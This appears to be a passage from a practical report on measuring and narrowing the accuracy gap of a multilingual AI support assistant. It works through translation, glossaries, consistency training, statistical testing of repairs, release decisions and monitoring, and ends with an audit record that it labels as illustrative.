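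Suppose the pump maker's assistant is right 90% of the time in English and 82% in Swahili. If 95% of the translated questions and 97% of the translated answers keep their meaning, the pipeline's accuracy is about

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.83

so two good translations gain only 1 point. The pipeline helps more where the assistant is weak in the user's language and the translator is strong.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured how translating claims into English affected two small models that judged them using fact-checking articles. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 50.5% for Romanian claims and from 24.7% to 64.2% for Greek ones. Qwen 2.5 7B started out more accurate in both languages and gained only 8 and 4 points, respectively. Llama scored 80% on a separate set of English claims, but because the claims differed, the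 remaining gap does not show exactly how much accuracy was lost in translation. Shah also counted only the verdict "refuted" as correct, so some of Llama's gain may come from a greater tendency to reject claims in English.

### Translating passages or the whole manual

*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2026; first circulated in 2025) compared three designs for answering general-knowledge questions from Wikipedia. The first translated the question into English and searched only English pages. The second searched pages in many languages with the original question. The third ran the same search as the second, then used Google Translate to translate the five best passages into English. The table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of questions.

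| Answering model | Translated question, English pages | Original question, pages in many languages | The same search, with passages translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 50.3% | 53.9% |
| Command-R 35B | 40.7% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.0% | 48.8% | 51.8% |

Translating the passages added 2.2 to 3.5 points, and using GPT-4o as the translator added another 2 to 3 points. Ranaldi and colleagues report larger gains in low-resource languages (3.7 to 5.0 points) than in high-resource ones (2.5 to 3.4). The figures for the two groups are less certain than the overall averages, because Command-R's overall gain of 2.2 points is smaller than its gain in either group.

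These results are weak evidence against translating questions at the pump maker. That design did worst partly because it could not use pages in other languages, which matters little here because nearly all of the company's pages are in English. Park and colleagues note that translating questions into English often brings large gains. The company can also search with both versions of the question and merge the two lists by rank, so that it can still find the Peruvian distributor's Spanish notice. Translating passages into English would change almost nothing, since most are already in English.

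The company could instead translate the English passages into the user's language. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* tested this in Korean with six models, scoring the answers by matching three-character sequences. Compared with no translation, plain translation changed scores by −1.0 to +2.2 points. When the system also labelled each translation with its estimated quality, scores rose by 1.9 to 6.8 points over the same baseline. In Chinese, where most of the best passages needed no translation, three of the six models did better without the labels.

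The same study shows that a model can introduce errors if it sees the question while polishing the translated passages. In 214 of 1,855 passages (11.5%), the rewriting added a name, place or date from the question that the original did not contain. One question asked when Gwisil Boksin, a Korean historical figure, died. The search returned a passage about Rumer Godden's death in 1998, and the rewritten version gave that date for Gwisil Boksin. At the pump maker, such a step could relabel the HV-45's torque table as the HV-40's. The translator should therefore not see the question, and a program should check that the translation keeps every figure and part number in the passage.

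Translating the whole manual gives users a source they can read, and people can check the translation before anyone relies on it. At an assumed 300 words per page and $0.15 per word, translating 3,000 pages costs $135,000 per language. The company could start with the pages that answer the most questions and those with safety instructions, but if only some pages are translated, they can rank above English pages that answer the user's question better.

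Keeping the translation current is harder than making it. If the company revises 5% of its pages each quarter, nearly a fifth of a translation that is never updated will be out of date after a year. An old Spanish page with the wrong torque value could then rank above the corrected English one in the search. Each translated page should carry the version number of its English original, and the system should remove the translated page from the search as soon as the original's version number changes.

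### A glossary of parts and labels

FRAGATA, the support search at the Galicia Supercomputing Center, uses a glossary instead of translating whole questions. Paramés-Estévez and colleagues report that it creates several versions of each query: a cleaned-up original, one with a likely typing error corrected, one with added words that suit the type of question, and one with technical terms replaced using a curated Spanish-English dictionary. It searches with all of them and weights each version separately when merging the results. A bad dictionary entry therefore does less harm than a bad translation would, because the original query still contributes to the results.

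FRAGATA has no Galician dictionary, but Galician benefits from its closeness to Spanish and from the multilingual embeddings. Paramés-Estévez and colleagues report that Spanish and Galician queries now find old tickets written in English, but they have not yet measured how often, so the system's gap between Galician and Spanish is unknown. Swahili has no close relative among the pump maker's languages and would need its own dictionary entries. More versions also mean more work for the reranker, which scores each candidate against several of them.

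A glossary can improve translations too. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that included information technology texts translated from English into German, Russian and Spanish. Giving the systems the proper terms consistently improved both the terms and the overall translation, while random terms helped less. Forcing a term into the output is riskier. *GLOSS-MT* (2026), which adds an editable dictionary to a translator for the Ghanaian language Twi, notes that forcing guarantees the term but slows translation and handles changing word forms poorly. The problem with word forms matters in Arabic, where the article and some prepositions attach to the noun.

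Local staff should be able to correct the glossary without a programmer. *TULUN* (2025), a tool for translating health texts into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, lets users edit its terms and shows which entries influenced each translation. The pump maker needs the same kind of record to find the entry that caused a wrong part name.

### Stronger models and human help

A stronger model needs no change to the documents, and in Anthropic's multiple-choice scores it helped most in low-resource languages. The pump maker could send the expensive model only the questions in its weaker languages. If 3% of questions are in Swahili and the stronger model costs five times as much, the bill rises by 12%. Adding Arabic, with another 7% of questions, would bring the total increase to 40%.

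This routing depends on the language detector, which may send the technician's mixed-language question to the weaker model. Raising the reasoning effort for one language also depends on the detector, and the company should measure the benefit before paying for it. Neither change helps if the search missed the relevant page.

Some questions should go to a person. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a voice assistant for farmers that had no step to reject or reroute garbled transcripts. The model answered them as fluently as clean ones, so farmers got answers to questions they had not asked. The pump maker's assistant should hand the conversation to a person when it finds no relevant passage, when the user repeats a question, and when a wrong answer could injure someone and the user is writing in a language that has not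 passed its test.

The person who takes over needs both the user's original message and its translation, and must be able to reply in the user's language. If 300 Swahili questions a month take ten minutes each, the work takes 50 hours a month. If English speakers get a torque value in seconds and Swahili speakers wait until Monday, the company has replaced unequal accuracy with unequal waiting times, which it should report.

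A cheaper remedy for missing warnings is to have professionals translate the manual's standard warnings once. A program can then insert the approved text before the relevant step, so the model does not have to write the warning itself.

### Why more consistency need not mean more accuracy

Several methods try to make a model give the same answer in every language. *PolyFact* compares four ways of training for this on multiple-choice questions about 58,807 facts in 12 languages. Supervised training uses the correct answers. DCO (direct consistency optimization) pulls together the probabilities that a model gives to the same answers in different languages, without using an answer key. CM-Align takes the model's English behaviour as the standard. The researchers' own method, a form of GRPO, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when all 12 languages are right. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

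| Training | Right in all 12 languages | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Accuracy, nine high-resource languages | Accuracy, three low-resource languages | Accuracy when writing its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.7% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 47.7% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 1.5% | 61.1% | 48.1% | 50.5% |
| DCO | 11.8% | 3.0% | 59.4% | 48.1% | 47.1% |
| CM-Align | 6.9% | 1.9% | 57.1% | 44.1% | 53.3% |
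| GRPO | 7.7% | 1.7% | 59.4% | 45.7% | 57.1% |

DCO improved consistency the most but did not improve answers in the model's own words, the kind an assistant's users get. GRPO improved those answers the most, but it also widened the multiple-choice gap between high-resource and low-resource languages from 11.9 to 13.7 points, because the stronger languages gained more. DCO raised the share of facts that the mainly English OLMo-2 got right in all 12 languages from 1.7% to 6.4%. It also raised the share for which the model gave the same wrong answer in all 12, from 1.5% to 4.1%.

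A small calculation shows how a model can come to agree with itself on a wrong answer. After ideal DCO training, the probability of an answer in one language is proportional to

(its old probability in that language) × (its old probability in the other language)^β

where β sets how strongly the other language pulls. Suppose a model gives the correct 25 N·m a probability of 60% in English and 20% in Swahili, and the wrong 40 N·m gets the rest. With β at 1 for both languages, 25 N·m ends up at 27% in both. The model is now perfectly consistent, and usually wrong in English too. With β at 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili, English barely moves and 25 N·m reaches 57% in English and 94% in Swahili.

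Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who developed DCO, report the same pattern for English and Swahili in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. Giving the two languages equal pull raised consistency from 49.4 to 59.2 out of 100, but English accuracy fell by 4.8 points while Swahili accuracy rose by 2.3. Giving Swahili the stronger pull lowered English accuracy by 11.7 points, whereas favoring English raised Swahili accuracy by 4.2 points without lowering English accuracy. Favoring English helps only where English is the more reliable language, so it could make the model less accurate on what it learned from Spanish sources. Liu and colleagues also warn that strict consistency can erase legitimate differences, such as rules that vary by country.

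Run-time steering, which changes the model's internal numbers while it answers, can do more damage. Manev (2026), *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Both steering and an instruction to take the perspective of someone from the relevant country brought the answers closer to those in the other language in eight of nine tests. But in one setting, steering towards Bulgarian made the results worse for 182 ordinary facts and better for only 36, while the instruction changed the results for such facts very little. Manev measured similarity to the model's answers in the other language, not correctness, so even the successful cases may not be more accurate. Like RoSh, steering requires access to the model's internals.

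The evidence is stronger for prompting a model to work in another language. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, models answered 54.6% of general factual questions correctly from memory when asked directly. Working through English raised this to 66.2%, and letting the model consider where the fact came from before choosing a language raised it to 70.4%. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 67.0% in Arabic and from 66.5% to 75.5% in English. Thirteen attempts in the language of the question, followed by a majority vote, reached only 61.2%. Letting the model choose the languages for thirteen attempts raised this to 75.0%, but that many attempts take many times the compute of one.

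Consistency in that study rose by 4 to 6 points more than the gain in accuracy could explain, so some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. Having the model work in one language and then in English within the same reply didn't help either, since its answer stayed the same 99% of the time. The pump maker should use such prompts only for questions it lets the model answer from memory, which excludes torque values.

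An auditor should therefore never accept a rise in consistency as proof of a repair.

### Checking a repair

Retesting only the questions that failed makes almost any repair look successful. Of the 44 questions that the assistant answered correctly in English but not in Swahili, it would perhaps answer ten correctly on a second attempt without any repair. The auditor should test the old and new versions of the assistant on the same fresh questions in every language.

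Suppose the company adds a glossary and a second search with the translated question. On 400 new Swahili questions, the new version corrects 24 old errors and makes 8 new ones. Accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, and McNemar's test gives (24 − 8)² / 32 = 8.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In English, the new version corrects 3 errors and makes 5, a loss of half a percentage point that could easily be due to chance. The auditor should still read the 13 new errors, because one wrong torque value may matter more than several corrected answers about delivery times.

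### Releasing, limiting or withdrawing a language

Before releasing the assistant in a language, the company should require evidence that it meets the minimum accuracy for each kind of question. To be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 95%, the company needs 59 correct answers out of 59, or no more than 3 errors in 153. If the assistant passes on every kind of question, the company can offer the full service in that language. If it fails only on dangerous questions, the company can send those to staff and let the assistant answer the rest.

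Withdrawing support for a language makes sense when errors are common everywhere or nobody can check the answers. But people will still write in that language, and the model will usually reply unless the system prevents it. The assistant needs a fixed, professionally translated message that explains what it cannot do and gives a contact who speaks the language. The company also has to consider what users will do without the assistant. If they would guess from an English table, a limited assistant that shows them the right page may be safer than none.

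Users can reasonably expect to be told about a measured weakness. A warning lets them check a figure or call a colleague, and publishing the results puts pressure on the company to improve. But a general notice that "answers in Swahili may be less accurate" leaves the checking to people who may be unable to read the English source. Users soon stop noticing a message that appears under every reply, and some will switch to English, which may not help them. A company can also treat the notice as permission not to close the gap.

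A useful warning is specific and tells the user what to do, as in "Check this torque against the table on page 212 before tightening." The company should show it only where the risk is real and test whether users understand and follow it in each language. Even a warning that users follow does not make up for failing a safety minimum.

### Watching the assistant in use

Logs can reveal problems that a test set missed, provided that the company separates them by language.

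| Signal | What it may mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user repeats or rewords a question | The first answer was wrong or unclear | The user may simply want more detail |
| The user switches to English | The assistant works poorly in the first language | Many people mix languages anyway, and those who switched for good look like English speakers |
| Refusals, handovers and replies without a source | A filter or search fails in that language | The questions may have changed |
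| Complaints | A serious or obvious error | Users may not notice errors or know where to complain |
| Fewer questions in a language | People have given up | Fewer pumps may be in use there |

The company should compare each language's results with its own earlier results as well as with English. When a language has few users, the company should wait for more data before judging a change. If Swahili speakers send 300 questions a month and normally repeat 10% of them, the number of repeats will vary between about 20 and 40 by chance alone. A Swahili speaker should therefore also read a random sample of conversations every month, including those with no apparent problems.

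Every language should be retested whenever the answering model changes, because quality in one language is a poor guide to quality in another. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a farm assistant in Pakistan, compared models as translators. Llama 3.3 scored 0.808 in Urdu, close to the best model's 0.835, but 0.000 in Punjabi, where the others scored between 0.491 and 0.746. Testing only Urdu would have missed this failure. Providers can also update a hosted model without notice, so the pump maker should run a small fixed set of questions every week and keep a separate, hidden set for full audits.

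A new embedding model changes every ranking, so at a minimum the hit rate has to be measured again in each language. New documents can also change rankings, though on a smaller scale. FRAGATA adds new tickets weekly, builds the updated index separately and checks that it has grown as expected before putting it into service, keeping the old one as a backup. Before switching, the pump maker could also test the new index on a hundred questions per language with known source pages, and keep the old index if the hit rate in any language falls by more than an agreed amount.

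### An audit record for the pump assistant

The record below uses invented figures and continues the example of the repaired assistant.

| Result | English | Spanish | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions answered correctly, of 400 (minimum 75%) | 334 (83.5%) | 332 (83.0%) | 322 (80.5%) | 328 (82.0%) |
| Gap from English in points, with 95% interval | – | 0.5 (−2.0 to 3.0) | 3.0 (−0.4 to 6.4) | 1.5 (−1.8 to 4.8) |
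| Loss rate from English | – | 4.2% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Errors in 153 questions on torque, pressure and electricity (at most 3) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Invented answers to 50 unanswerable questions (at most 5) | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Technical questions wrongly rejected, of 400 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| **Decision** | **Release** | **Release** | **Limit** | **Limit** |

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| System tested | Support assistant 2.1 with its live instructions, filters and customer profiles; document index of 1 December 2026 |
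| Questions and grading | New parallel questions from English and Spanish sources; two bilingual graders per language, working separately |
| Changes since the last audit | Second search with the question in English; glossary of 350 terms; new filter examples in Arabic and Swahili |
| Main remaining cause | The model takes figures from the HV-45 table when the question is about the HV-40 |
| Limits in Arabic and Swahili | For torque, pressure and electricity, the assistant shows the manual page and passes the question to a technician who speaks the language; without a supporting passage, it gives no figure |
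| Notice to users | A message in Arabic or Swahili explains the handover and the expected wait; results for all four languages are on the support page |
| Not tested | Voice messages; Swahili as people write it on the Tanzanian coast |
| Monitoring | Weekly fixed questions; monthly reading of 50 conversations per language; waiting times by language |
| Responsible | Head of technical support, who can withdraw a language the same day |
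| Next full test | 1 June 2027, or before any change of answering model, embedding model or filter |
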